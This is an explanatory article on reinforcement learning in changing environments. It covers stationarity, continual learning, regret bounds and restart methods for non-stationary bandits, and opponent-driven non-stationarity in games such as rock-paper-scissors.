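# Changing rewards and multiple tasks as tests of general learning in reinforcement learning

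## What are a stationary environment and a general learner?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The program is called an agent, the score is its reward, and everything it interacts with is its environment. The field has produced programs that beat champions at Go and at the video game Dota 2, and its methods are used in one stage of training chatbots. Most of its theory, and most of the test problems used to compare algorithms, assume stationarity, meaning that the rules linking actions to rewards stay the same while the agent learns. Some researchers hold that tests built on this assumption favor narrow skill, and that only tests with changing rewards and tasks can show whether an agent learns in a general way.

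### An agent in a grid

In a simple example, an agent moves around a square grid of cells, some of which contain jelly beans or onions. At each time step it can move forward one cell, turn left or turn right, and it collects any item it walks onto. It receives a reward of +1 for a jelly bean, −1 for an onion and 0 for anything else. This is a simplified version of a testbed that Platanios, Saparov and Mitchell (2020) built at Carnegie Mellon University and described in *Jelly Bean World*.

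The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. Here, it consists of the agent's position and heading and the locations of the remaining items. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, it might include the rule "if a bean lies straight ahead, move forward."

What the agent should maximise is the return, the total of the rewards still to come. Usually the total is discounted, so that later rewards count for less:

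G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the one after, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent can have one bean on its next move or two beans on its fifth, and cannot have both. With γ = 0.9 the two beans are worth 2 × 0.9⁴, about 1.31, so the walk pays. With γ = 0.5 they are worth only 0.125, and the agent should take the near one. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. A great deal of reinforcement learning consists of estimating values from experience and then preferring the actions that lead to states of high value.

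Most experiments divide the agent's life into episodes. After 500 steps, for example, the experimenter stops the run and returns the agent and the items to their starting cells. These resets help the agent considerably. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that resets let the agent sample many runs from the same controlled conditions, and that they can also rescue it from a bad position or restore what it has used up. If the agent has collected all the beans nearby, it doesn't have to cope with the shortage for long, because the next reset puts them back.

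### What stationarity requires

The standard mathematical model of this setting is the Markov decision process. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) defines it in the usual way, as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. In the grid, the route the agent took to its cell does not change them.

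In a Markov decision process, p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′ and reward r. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) defines the process as stationary if this distribution does not change over time, so that pₜ = p at every time step t, and as non-stationary otherwise. A change in either the transition probabilities or the reward distribution therefore makes the environment non-stationary.

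A stationary environment can still involve chance. If a forward move fails one time in ten, the grid is stationary as long as that probability never changes. The grid can also look different from moment to moment, since a bean that disappears when the agent collects it changes the state but not the rules. Even in a stationary environment, the agent's own experience changes as it learns, because it runs into onions often at first and rarely once it has practised. The literature uses the term loosely here. The review *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the reward, the state and the policy among the things that can be non-stationary, and adds that deep learning models are suited mainly to data with a fixed distribution. Changing data is a real difficulty for neural networks, but an agent meets it even in an environment that is stationary in Chen and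 Allen's sense.

For the theory, the narrower condition buys a great deal. In a finite, stationary Markov decision process there is always at least one fixed policy that does at least as well as every other policy from every state. The values v(s) under such a policy satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

v(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ v(s′)],

in which the sum runs over all next states and rewards. The same function v stands on both sides. An agent can therefore come back to a cell a thousand times and use every visit to improve one estimate. Once p varies with time, the left side becomes vₜ(s) and the right side contains vₜ₊₁(s′), and the best policy turns into a list of policies, one for each time step. In a life without resets the agent passes each time step once. Unless the changes follow some pattern, it has nothing to average over.

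### Three ways the grid can change

Suppose the reward changes at step 100,000, so that onions now bring +1 and beans −1. The map, the walls and the effects of every move stay the same, so what the agent has learned about getting around still applies, and only its preferences are wrong. Platanios and colleagues call a rule that sets which reward function applies at which time a reward schedule.

Suppose instead that the agent faces several tasks in turn: collecting beans, collecting onions, and walking as far as possible from its starting point. In each stretch of its life it faces one of the three, with probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 per cent at first, and 10, 10 and 80 per cent later. The task mixture has shifted, but each task is unchanged and still fits Khetarpal and colleagues' definition of a task as a stationary Markov decision process. Even so, an agent that neglected long walks because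 they were rarely rewarded now performs badly in most stretches.

The third possibility is a change in dynamics. Part of the grid freezes over, and a forward move there carries the agent two cells. Beans are as rewarding as before, so the agent's preferences are still right, but its knowledge of how to satisfy them is out of date.

These changes often come together. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) use a grid with ten versions that share the same cells and moves but differ in where the walls and rewards are. At every step, the environment switches version with probability 0.001, without notifying the agent. Rewards and dynamics therefore change together, while the distribution over versions stays fixed. The researchers ran two forms of Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates the return for each action in each state and moves that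 estimate a little towards each new outcome. One form always moved its estimates a tenth of the way, while the other moved them less and less until it had in effect stopped. Over 250 runs, the form that kept adjusting earned more reward on average, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

In *Position*, a paper on agents in commercial and industrial use, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) observe that changes in goals mostly come from people, as when a regulator tightens a rule or a company revises its priorities. Dynamics change with the seasons or as hardware wears out. They add that an agent can also change its own environment. For example, a system that keeps recommending one kind of video may alter what its users like.

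### Train, freeze, score

If a fixed best policy exists, it makes sense to look for it, stop, and measure the result, and researchers usually do this. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) describes the practice as a training phase, in which the algorithm is supposed to converge, followed by a testing phase, in which researchers judge the finished policy by its average return over many episodes. Before testing, the agent is frozen, meaning that its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside its neural network) stop changing.

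Such experiments often use two algorithms, DQN and PPO. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the return from each available action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely and limiting how much each update can change the policy.

Behdin and colleagues call the practice "train-then-fix" and find that most of the field's famous results used it, including the backgammon program TD-Gammon, AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol, OpenAI Five's win over the Dota 2 world champions, the racing agent GT Sophy, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. They do not think it was a mistake in these cases, because the environments were stationary or easy to simulate, or the agent had to perform only briefly. In draughts,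 which a program has provably solved, further learning could not improve the play. They object that the practice has spread to settings where none of these conditions hold.

Some systems do continue to learn after deployment. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that kept learning from live results which driver to send to which passenger. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day, replaces its model with a retrained one every hour and a half to two hours. One could describe Cursor Tab as a frozen agent that is replaced very often, so in this respect the difference between freezing an agent and letting it keep learning is a matter of degree.

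### Many tasks, one learner

An agent whose learning has been frozen can still score highly at collecting beans, but that score doesn't show whether it could learn a different task. In these tests, general learning means learning many different, unforeseen tasks with one learning procedure. This definition rules out listing the tasks in advance and building a component for each, as well as retuning the algorithm whenever the task changes.

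The definition concerns how an agent acquires skills, so having many skills is not enough. An agent that starts out having mastered a thousand tasks may still be slow to learn the next one. DQN shows that a learning algorithm can also be more general than any single agent it trains. The algorithm reached human-level scores on Atari video games and learned dozens of them, but it had to train a new network from scratch for each game.

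Multi-task, lifelong and continual learning are three research settings that go beyond a single task. Khetarpal and colleagues remark that researchers have often used the three terms interchangeably.

In multi-task learning, the aim is to do well across a set of tasks. The grid agent might practise beans, onions and long walks in any order until it is good at all three, and then stop. In the scheme that Khetarpal and colleagues propose, multi-task learning requires several skills and work in several domains. Continual learning, for which they treat "lifelong" as a synonym, also requires learning on the job, using memory and computation efficiently, and coping with a changing distribution of tasks.

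Abel and colleagues define continual reinforcement learning more sharply, as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead defines it as reinforcement learning in non-stationary environments, which is a condition on the environment and leaves open what the best agent would do. Bowling and Elelimy say there is no consensus on the definition. A problem can also belong to more than one setting. The grid with ten versions is a multi-task problem, and it is also continual by Abel and colleagues' definition, because any policy the agent settles on will be wrong after the next switch.

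Never-ending learning began outside reinforcement learning. Its model case is NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, a program that had been reading the web continuously since January 2010 and had gathered about 120 million beliefs by the time Mitchell and colleagues (2018) described it in *Never-ending learning*. Platanios and colleagues extended the idea to reinforcement learning agents. Their agent stays in one environment with no resets and no separate test phase, so all of its past is training and everything it does next is evaluated. It must learn many related tasks without being given a list of them. In the grid, the agent gets no signal when the task changes from collecting beans to collecting onions.

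Platanios and colleagues wrote that, "to the best of our understanding", this missing list separated never-ending from lifelong learning. The gap has since narrowed. Meinert and colleagues, writing about continual learning, want agents that receive no task labels or boundaries, are never reset, and learn throughout. They stress that none of these conditions implies the other two. For example, an agent can learn without pause and still be reset every 500 steps. Never-ending learning remains distinctive because it builds such conditions into the setting from the start, whereas Abel and colleagues' definition of continual learning depends on how the best agents behave and permits episodes.

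### A claim without an argument

Platanios and colleagues ask, among other things, that a testbed for never-ending learning allow rewards to depend on time, because they consider stationarity "not realistic in even simple adversarial and multi-agent settings". They give no example or argument for this. Their closest support is a table comparing testbeds, which classes Go, StarCraft and Dota as non-stationary "without assumptions about the adversaries". The rules of Go do not change during a game or between games, so if a Go player's environment is non-stationary, the change has to come from the opponent.

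## What fails when rewards change, and how much must any learner lose?

Whether an opponent or a reward schedule changes the rewards, an action that used to give high rewards stops doing so, and the learner gets no signal when this happens. Some of the resulting loss comes from using algorithms designed for fixed rewards, and better algorithms avoid it. No learner can avoid the rest, and theorists can say roughly how large it is.

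### Where the algorithms rely on fixed rewards

One way to solve the Bellman optimality equation is to guess the values v, compute the right side from that guess, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.9, an error of 10 falls to at most 9 after one round, 8.1 after two, and about 0.05 after 50. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and the procedure approaches it from any starting guess.

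Q-learning approaches the same solution from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities. When action a in state s brings reward r and next state s′, the agent updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here α is the step size. In a finite environment the estimates converge if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The first condition on the step sizes lets the agent correct any starting error, and the second makes the noise die out. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … meets both. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) notes that Q-learning also relies on the environment being stationary.

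A change in rewards changes the solution. If no reward changes by more than δ, no value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). Swapping beans and onions in the grid changes rewards by 2, so with γ = 0.9 some values may change by as much as 20. Q-learning will move toward the new solution, but its steps may already be close to zero. The condition that guarantees convergence also makes the agent slow to adapt after a change, which is why the Q-learner with shrinking steps did worse in Abel and colleagues' grid with ten versions.

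Stored experience causes a similar delay. DQN keeps past transitions in a buffer and trains on random samples from it. Suppose the buffer holds the last million steps, and the reward for some action flips from +1 to −1. After 100,000 steps, nine-tenths of the samples still carry the old reward. If the agent takes the action at a steady rate, the action's average reward in the buffer stays positive until new transitions have replaced half the contents, which takes 500,000 steps.

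Old data can also make an agent overconfident. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn a model of their environment's dynamics and plan with it. A model fitted to all past data is biased towards the old dynamics. Its error bars still narrow as data accumulate, because they are calculated as if all the data came from one unchanging system. The researchers tested this on a radio-controlled car that had to swing round and park. From the 14th episode, they gradually cut its maximum throttle. By the 30th, the learner that kept all its data could not complete the manoeuvre, but one that periodically emptied its data buffer could. Here the dynamics changed while the task stayed the same, but outdated rewards bias an estimate in the same way.

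### Two arms

The simplest setting for measuring such losses is the multi-armed bandit, a decision process with a single state. The learner repeatedly chooses one of K actions, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose.

Suppose arm A pays 0.8 on average for the first 1,000 pulls and 0.2 from then on. Arm B always pays 0.4, and the learner has estimated B correctly. The learner is greedy, meaning that it always pulls the arm with the higher estimate. If it estimates A by averaging everything A has ever paid, then n pulls after the change the estimate is, in expectation,

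(800 + 0.2n) / (1,000 + n).

This falls below 0.4 only once n passes 2,000. Each of those pulls yields 0.2 less reward than B would have, so the learner loses about 400 in total reward because of its long memory.

A second learner uses a constant step size of 0.1, moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward. Its expected estimate n pulls after the change is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 0.4 after 11 pulls. This learner loses about 2 units of reward because of the change.

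A constant step makes the estimate permanently noisy. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. After 1,000 pulls, the average of all A's rewards has a standard error of about 0.013. With a constant step of 0.1, the standard error stays at about 0.09 however many more pulls follow, because the estimate is only as precise as an average of 19 rewards. This hardly matters while B's average reward is 0.4. If it were 0.7, the estimate for A would often fall below B's by chance, and the learner would keep switching to the worse arm.

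Neither learner copes with the opposite change, in which A stays at 0.8 and B rises to 0.9. A greedy learner has stopped pulling B, so it will rarely discover the improvement. When rewards can change, a learner has to keep trying arms that look bad for as long as it runs, and it loses reward whenever those arms really are worse.

### The best fixed arm is a weak standard

Static regret, a common standard, is the reward a learner loses compared with holding the best single arm, chosen in hindsight, for the whole run. Over the first 3,000 pulls, A yields 800 + 400 = 1,200 on average, and B yields 3,000 × 0.4 = 1,200. The learner with the long memory, which averages all its data, pulls A throughout, so its expected static regret is zero. Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best arm at each moment. Pulling A for 1,000 pulls and then B for 2,000 would yield 1,600 on average, so the learner's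 dynamic regret is 400. The arms tie at 3,000 pulls because A's average over all the data has fallen to B's 0.4. Beyond that point, A's average is below B's, and B is the better arm to have held from the start.

Static regret is the usual measure for adversarial bandits, where an adversary sets the reward of every arm at every step, anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner cannot assume that the rewards come from a probability distribution. It has to randomise, because an adversary that could predict its next arm could set that arm's reward to 0 and all the others to 1.

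Exp3 is a standard algorithm for the purpose. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, write it out in full. Each arm k has a weight wₖ, which starts at 1, and the learner repeats three steps:

1. Pull arm k with probability pₖ = (1 − η) wₖ/Σw + η/K. The number η, between 0 and 1, guarantees every arm some chance.
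2. Divide the reward x by the probability of the arm that produced it, which gives x̂ = x/pₖ. For every other arm, set x̂ = 0.
3. Multiply each arm's weight by exp(ηx̂/K).

The division in the second step corrects for how seldom the learner pulls some arms. If it pulls an arm one time in 20, each reward from that arm counts 20 times, so the estimates are right on average. With two arms, equal weights and η = 0.1, a reward of 1 raises an arm's probability from 0.5 to about 0.52. The same reward from an arm at the minimum probability of 0.05 multiplies that arm's weight by 2.7.

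Over T steps, a well-tuned Exp3 keeps its expected static regret to the order of √(KT log K), whatever rewards the adversary sets, so its average loss per step against the best fixed arm tends to zero. But like the averaging learner, Exp3 counts old rewards as much as new ones, because the logarithm of an arm's weight is proportional to the total reward credited to it so far. In the two-arm example, A leads B by about 400 units of reward when the rewards change, and the lead shrinks by 0.2 per step, so it again takes about 2,000 steps to disappear. Besbes and colleagues point out that the best fixed arm can fall behind choosing the best arm at every step by an amount proportional to T. In that case, a learner can match the best fixed arm and still lose a constant amount per step relative to the best changing choice.

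If the rewards change S − 1 times, the best achievable orders are √(KT) for static regret and √(SKT) for dynamic regret. Marinov and Zimmert proved in 2021 that no learner can guarantee both orders against an adversary that reacts to its choices. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) shows that the result holds even if the payoffs contain no noise and the learner knows S.

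In their construction, the first arm always has a loss of 1/2. The second arm's loss is normally 1 but sometimes drops to 0, and the adversary resets it to 1 as soon as the learner tries that arm. Exploring therefore adds loss without any benefit, while a learner that doesn't explore misses every period when the second arm is better. If the adversary must fix its whole plan in advance, these periods last long enough to make up for the loss from exploring. For this case, Qian and Wei construct an algorithm that achieves both orders, again with noise-free payoffs and known S. An opponent that learns during play also reacts to the learner, though it is seldom as perfectly hostile as this adversary.

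### A floor for every learner

If rewards could change without any limit, dynamic regret would tell us little. With a new best arm drawn at random at every step, no learner could do better than guess. Besbes and colleagues therefore limit the total change. Write μₖ,ₜ for the mean reward of arm k at step t. The variation budget V is a bound on the sum of the largest changes from each step to the next:

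Σₜ maxₖ |μₖ,ₜ₊₁ − μₖ,ₜ| ≤ V.

The two-arm example uses a budget of 0.6. A budget of 10 would allow ten swings across the whole range from 0 to 1, a thousand shifts of 0.01, or a slow continuous drift.

For a given V, every learner must lose at least a certain amount in the worst case. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) gives a short version of the argument. It divides the run into epochs of τ pulls each. In every epoch, one arm pays 1/2 + ε on average and the others pay 1/2. The good arm is chosen at random, independently for each epoch, so nothing learned in one epoch helps in the next.

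It takes about 1/ε² tosses to tell apart two coins whose chances of heads differ by ε. Finding the good arm among K therefore takes about K/ε² pulls. Now choose ε = √(K/τ). The number of pulls required is then τ, which means that the epoch is over by the time the learner could be confident. Whatever it does, it spends a good part of the epoch on wrong arms and loses an amount of order ετ = √(Kτ). With T/τ epochs, the total loss is of order

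(T/τ) × √(Kτ) = T√(K/τ).

Shorter epochs make this larger, but they also use more of the budget. Each switch changes the means by ε, so the whole run uses about εT/τ = T√K/τ^(3/2), and this may not exceed V. The shortest permissible epoch is therefore τ = K^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3). Substituting it into the total gives a regret of order

(KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

With two arms, a million pulls and a budget of 10, there are about 368 epochs of about 2,715 pulls each, and the good arm is better by only 0.027. The formula gives an unavoidable loss of order 27,000. For fixed rewards the order is √(KT), about 1,400, so the changes raise the loss roughly nineteenfold.

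Both figures leave out constant factors, which can be large. For fixed rewards, Wei and Srivastava cite a proved lower bound of √(KT)/20 and an algorithm with a proved upper bound of 49√(KT). In the example, these bounds are 71 and about 69,000. The formulas are more reliable for describing how the loss grows. When V stays fixed and the run gets longer, the loss per pull falls in proportion to T^(−1/3), compared with T^(−1/2) for fixed rewards. When V grows in proportion to T, as it does if an agent's surroundings keep changing at a steady rate, as in never-ending learning, the worst-case loss per pull doesn't fall as the run gets longer.

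The worst case is many changes, each too small to notice in time. If the same budget of 10 covers ten changes of size 1, the order √(SKT) applies with S = 11, and the figure drops to about 4,700. Large changes cause more loss at first, but a learner detects them quickly.

Noise causes only part of the unavoidable loss. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) separates the loss from estimating an arm using noisy rewards from the loss from checking on arms that may have improved unobserved. If rewards are fixed and noise-free, the learner can try each arm once and then stay with the best, losing at most 2 in the example. If rewards are noise-free but may change within the budget, the unavoidable loss is of order √(KVT), about 4,500 in the example. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) proves that a lower bound of the T^(2/3)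 form also holds beyond separate arms, in problems where each action's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features and the weights drift.

### Forgetting on purpose

A learner can come close to this floor if it discards old data at the right rate. The most direct method is a sliding window, which bases estimates on only the last w pulls. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, split the resulting error into drift and noise. Drift arises because some data in the window predate recent changes. Each change affects w later estimates, so drift adds about wV to the loss over the run. With K separate arms, each has about w/K observations in the window, so noise adds about T√(K/w). Lengthening the window increases drift but reduces noise, and the two terms are equal at w = K^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3). This is the epoch length from the lower bound, and it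 gives a total loss of the same order as the floor.

Discounting is similar but more gradual. Each reward counts for a little less at every step, as it does with the constant step size in the two-arm example.

Besbes and colleagues use a cruder method, which restarts Exp3 with fresh weights after a fixed number of pulls. Mean rewards change little within each batch of pulls between restarts, so the best fixed arm for that batch does nearly as well as switching to the best arm at every pull. This lets them turn Exp3's guarantee against the best fixed arm into one against the best arm at every pull. The total regret bound matches the lower bound except for a factor that depends on the logarithm of K. In simulations with two arms whose mean rewards followed sine waves, and with V fixed at 3, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When V grew as √T, the measured exponent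 was 0.92 and the predicted one 0.83, so the formula is only a rough guide at these run lengths (up to 40,000 pulls).

The designer needs V to set the window or the restart interval, but in practice hardly anyone knows it. Cheung and colleagues divide the run into blocks and let Exp3 choose the window length for each block, treating each candidate length as an arm. The regret rises from order V^(1/3) T^(2/3) to V^(1/4) T^(3/4), a factor of about 2.6 with V = 10 and a million pulls. Not knowing V can increase regret by more than this when rewards have no noise. Zhang proves that any single policy that doesn't know V must sometimes do worse than the best policy that does, by a factor of order (T/K)^(1/4), or about 27 in the example.

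A third approach is to test for change and restart only when the test finds one. The test compares recent rewards with earlier ones and signals a change if they differ by more than chance would explain. A low threshold causes false alarms, which discard good data, while a high one delays detection. A drop from 0.8 to 0.2 can be detected within a few pulls, but a shift of 0.027 takes well over a thousand. The learner must also pull arms it doesn't favour so that the test has recent data on them. *DAL* (2025) takes this approach by adding a change detector to an ordinary bandit algorithm, and it needs no advance knowledge of the changes.

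For several years the leading method in theory was MASTER, which Wei and Luo published in 2021. It turns a suitable algorithm for fixed rewards into one for changing rewards, apparently with the best possible order of regret and without knowing V. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, found that MASTER's tests for change cannot trigger in any run shorter than 1.24 billion steps. With the settings proposed for bandits, the minimum is 143 billion even with two arms. Up to about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, the regret bound exceeds the total reward available and so guarantees nothing. In runs of practical length MASTER in effect restarts at random, and in the researchers' simulations methods with a proper change detector consistently beat it.

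### From arms to states

With many states, a single change can alter the values of states far from it. If a gap in one of the grid's walls closes, the value changes for every cell whose best route went through the gap, including cells the agent hasn't visited for a long time.

Even an agent that knows exactly what has changed may have to redo most of its calculation. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) consider an already solved process with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. A change then shifts some probability from one next state to another, for a single action in a single state. The agent is told of the change at once and only has to keep its estimate of the starting state's value approximately right. They prove that over a long sequence of such changes, the average computing time per change must in the worst case be almost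 proportional to S × A × H, roughly the number of entries in the full table of values.

The proof depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. It translates another problem into this one, that of deciding whether any set in one long list, C₁, C₂, …, lies wholly inside some set in another, B₁, B₂, …. Under the hypothesis, no method is much faster than comparing every pair. Papadimitriou and Peng build a decision process in which choosing a set B leads to a random element of it, and only the elements of the current C lead on to reward. The starting state's value is at least H/4 if the current C fits inside one of the Bs, and at most H/100 if no C comes close to fitting. Moving to the next C takes only a few small changes. If the agent could update the starting state's value quickly after each change, it would solve the set problem faster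 than the hypothesis allows.

This limit concerns computing time, whereas the regret bounds concern data, so a learner faces both. It is also a worst case. When the only change is that new actions become available, values can only rise, and the average time for an approximate update doesn't depend on the number of states. The theorem covers processes whose states are listed separately. For agents that estimate values with a neural network or another approximation, Papadimitriou and Peng conjecture a similar result. They suggest that after a change, an agent should explore further while this helps and then start from scratch.

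RestartQ-UCB, introduced by Mao and colleagues, is an earlier version of Q-learning with restarts. It sets every entry in its table to the highest possible value, so that untried actions look attractive, and resets the table on a fixed schedule. Its dynamic regret grows as Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3), where Δ is a variation budget covering both rewards and transition probabilities. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) finds RestartQ-UCB wasteful in practice, because each reset erases everything the algorithm has learned, even if nothing in the environment has changed.

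Three gentler resets have been proposed. A partial restart raises each learned value only by the most it could have changed, which requires knowing the budget. An adaptive restart happens when the agent expects to gain from it. Suppose that, over periods of equal length, the agent earned 20 while first learning, has since earned as much as 100, and now earns 60. Over n remaining periods, carrying on would earn 60n and restarting would earn 20 + 100(n − 1), so restarting earns more only if more than two periods remain. A selective restart combines the two ideas and adjusts only the entries on the path that led to the altered outcome, raising them if the outcome has improved and lowering them if it has got worse. In experiments in small simulated environments, the best variants cut dynamic regret by 74 per cent when the environments were randomly generated and by 91 per cent in a "combination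 lock" designed to be hard to explore. The new variants have no regret guarantees of their own yet.

In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) report an error in MASTER's proof that they believe cannot be repaired. They also prove the first lower bound for decision processes that change abruptly N times over T episodes, of order √(SAH³NT), and present a method that matches it up to logarithmic factors. The method runs an ordinary learning algorithm but occasionally sets aside an episode for random actions. It uses the data from these episodes only to test for changes in rewards and transitions, and restarts the learner when a test indicates a change. It needs no advance knowledge of the changes, but the proof requires them to be far enough apart and to occur in states the agent can reach. In the paper's experiments, it beat all the competing methods, even when the environment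 drifted gradually.

DARLING is hard to apply to large problems because in the worst case it keeps a separate reward history for every combination of state, action and step in the episode. A ten-by-ten grid with four headings, three actions and 500 steps would need 600,000 histories, not counting the transitions or the positions of the beans. Larger problems require approximation, and the usual remedy there is to limit how much past data the learner uses. Iten and colleagues prove a regret bound for continuous states that has the familiar trade-off between too little data and outdated data. When they used neural networks, they also periodically moved the parameters a fifth of the way back to fresh random values. Emptying the buffer would not by itself help a network that suffers from loss of plasticity, a decline in its ability to learn anything new.

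Some agents must learn from past records alone and can't try actions to see what happens. For this case, Li and colleagues test whether the optimal Q-values differ before and after each candidate date, then learn only from the most recent stretch without a detectable change. Their example is a 2018 study in which trainee doctors in the United States received phone messages encouraging them to be active. Such messages can lose their effect as people get used to them. They estimate that in some medical specialties, a policy learned from the recent stretch would add about 100 steps per person per day.

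## Why does rock-paper-scissors already break the assumption?

Suppose two programs play rock-paper-scissors for thousands of rounds, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The rules never change, and the game has a single state. But each program's reward for playing paper depends on how often the other plays rock, which can change from round to round.

### The reward that an opponent creates

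The players move at the same time, so neither knows what its move will meet. The most it can work out is an average over the opponent's policy. Write u(a, b) for the payoff of move a against move b, and qₜ(b) for the probability that the opponent plays b in round t. The expected reward for a is then

rₜ(a) = Σ qₜ(b) u(a, b),

in which the sum runs over the opponent's three moves. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so its expected reward is qₜ(rock) − qₜ(scissors). The payoff table u has no time index. Any change comes from q.

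Suppose the opponent first favours rock and later favours scissors:

| Opponent plays rock, paper, scissors | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

Paper was the best move and is now the worst. The probability that it brings +1 has dropped from 0.5 to 0.25, so the environment is non-stationary by Chen and Allen's definition. The player is like the bandit learner whose best arm became a bad choice without warning. A move's expected reward can change by at most the total change in the opponent's probabilities (0.5 here), so an opponent whose probabilities shift slowly uses up the variation budget slowly.

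Surveys of multi-agent learning also use rock-paper-scissors as their example. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) describes two learners that each drift towards whatever beats the move the other plays most, which makes the other drift too. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) adds that the environment may be stationary in principle but non-stationary as each agent perceives it. Researchers call this the moving target problem.

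### Fixed, learning and adversarial opponents

If the opponent always uses the same probabilities, the player faces an ordinary three-armed bandit. Against the first policy in the table, paper is always the best move. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that single-agent learning methods are enough in this case. A fixed opponent may even react to the player. Suppose it always plays the move that would have beaten the player's previous one. Its rule never changes, so the game is a stationary Markov decision process with the player's last move as the state. A learner will soon win every round, because the opponent's next move is always predictable. After the learner plays rock, for example, the opponent plays paper.

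A learning opponent changes its policy in response to past rounds, including the player's own moves, so the player can influence how it changes, unlike a reward schedule, which changes regardless of what the agent does. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this matters in a very simple zero-sum game, where each player's gain is the other's loss. An agent that treated its opponent's learning as beyond its influence got worse during training, while one that accounted for its influence converged smoothly to a winning strategy.

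An adversarial opponent does whatever hurts the player most. In a zero-sum game, a learning opponent also tends to hurt the player by pursuing its own reward, but it lags behind because it has to infer the player's policy from past rounds. Exp3 can achieve low static regret against an adversary, but Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that this measure is no longer adequate once the adversary adapts during play. A comparison with someone who had always played paper, for example, assumes that the opponent would have made the same moves, when a learning opponent would have noticed and played scissors.

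Whether Go, StarCraft and Dota are non-stationary therefore depends on the opponent. Platanios and colleagues' claim that they are is true against an opponent that learns, at least while its policy keeps changing, but false against a program with a fixed policy. Game theorists have long studied whether two learners' policies ever stop changing.

### Chasing the other player's record

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best reply to that record. Suppose player A opens with rock and player B with paper. In round 2, B has seen only rock and stays with paper, while A has seen only paper and switches to scissors, which wins. A's record now holds one rock and one scissors. Against that record rock would have earned 0.5 per round, paper 0 and scissors −0.5, so B plays rock in round 3. If two moves tie, let a player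 stay with its current one. Play then runs as follows:

| Rounds | A plays | B plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | B |
| 2 | scissors | paper | A |
| 3–4 | scissors | rock | B |
| 5–7 | paper | rock | A |
| 8–11 | paper | scissors | B |
| 12–16 | rock | scissors | A |
| 17–22 | rock | paper | B |

The loser always switches next, but each stretch before a switch lasts one round longer than the last, because recent moves must outweigh a longer record. Around round 1,000, a stretch lasts about 45 rounds. Around round 1,000,000, it lasts about 1,400, which is a far smaller share of the game. Each player's overall frequencies therefore approach one third for each move. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

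Only the frequency of each move settles. Each player repeats a single move for a stretch of rounds, during which the opponent's reward for each reply is exactly +1, 0 or −1. A stretch or two later, the player has switched moves, and each of the three rewards goes to a different reply.

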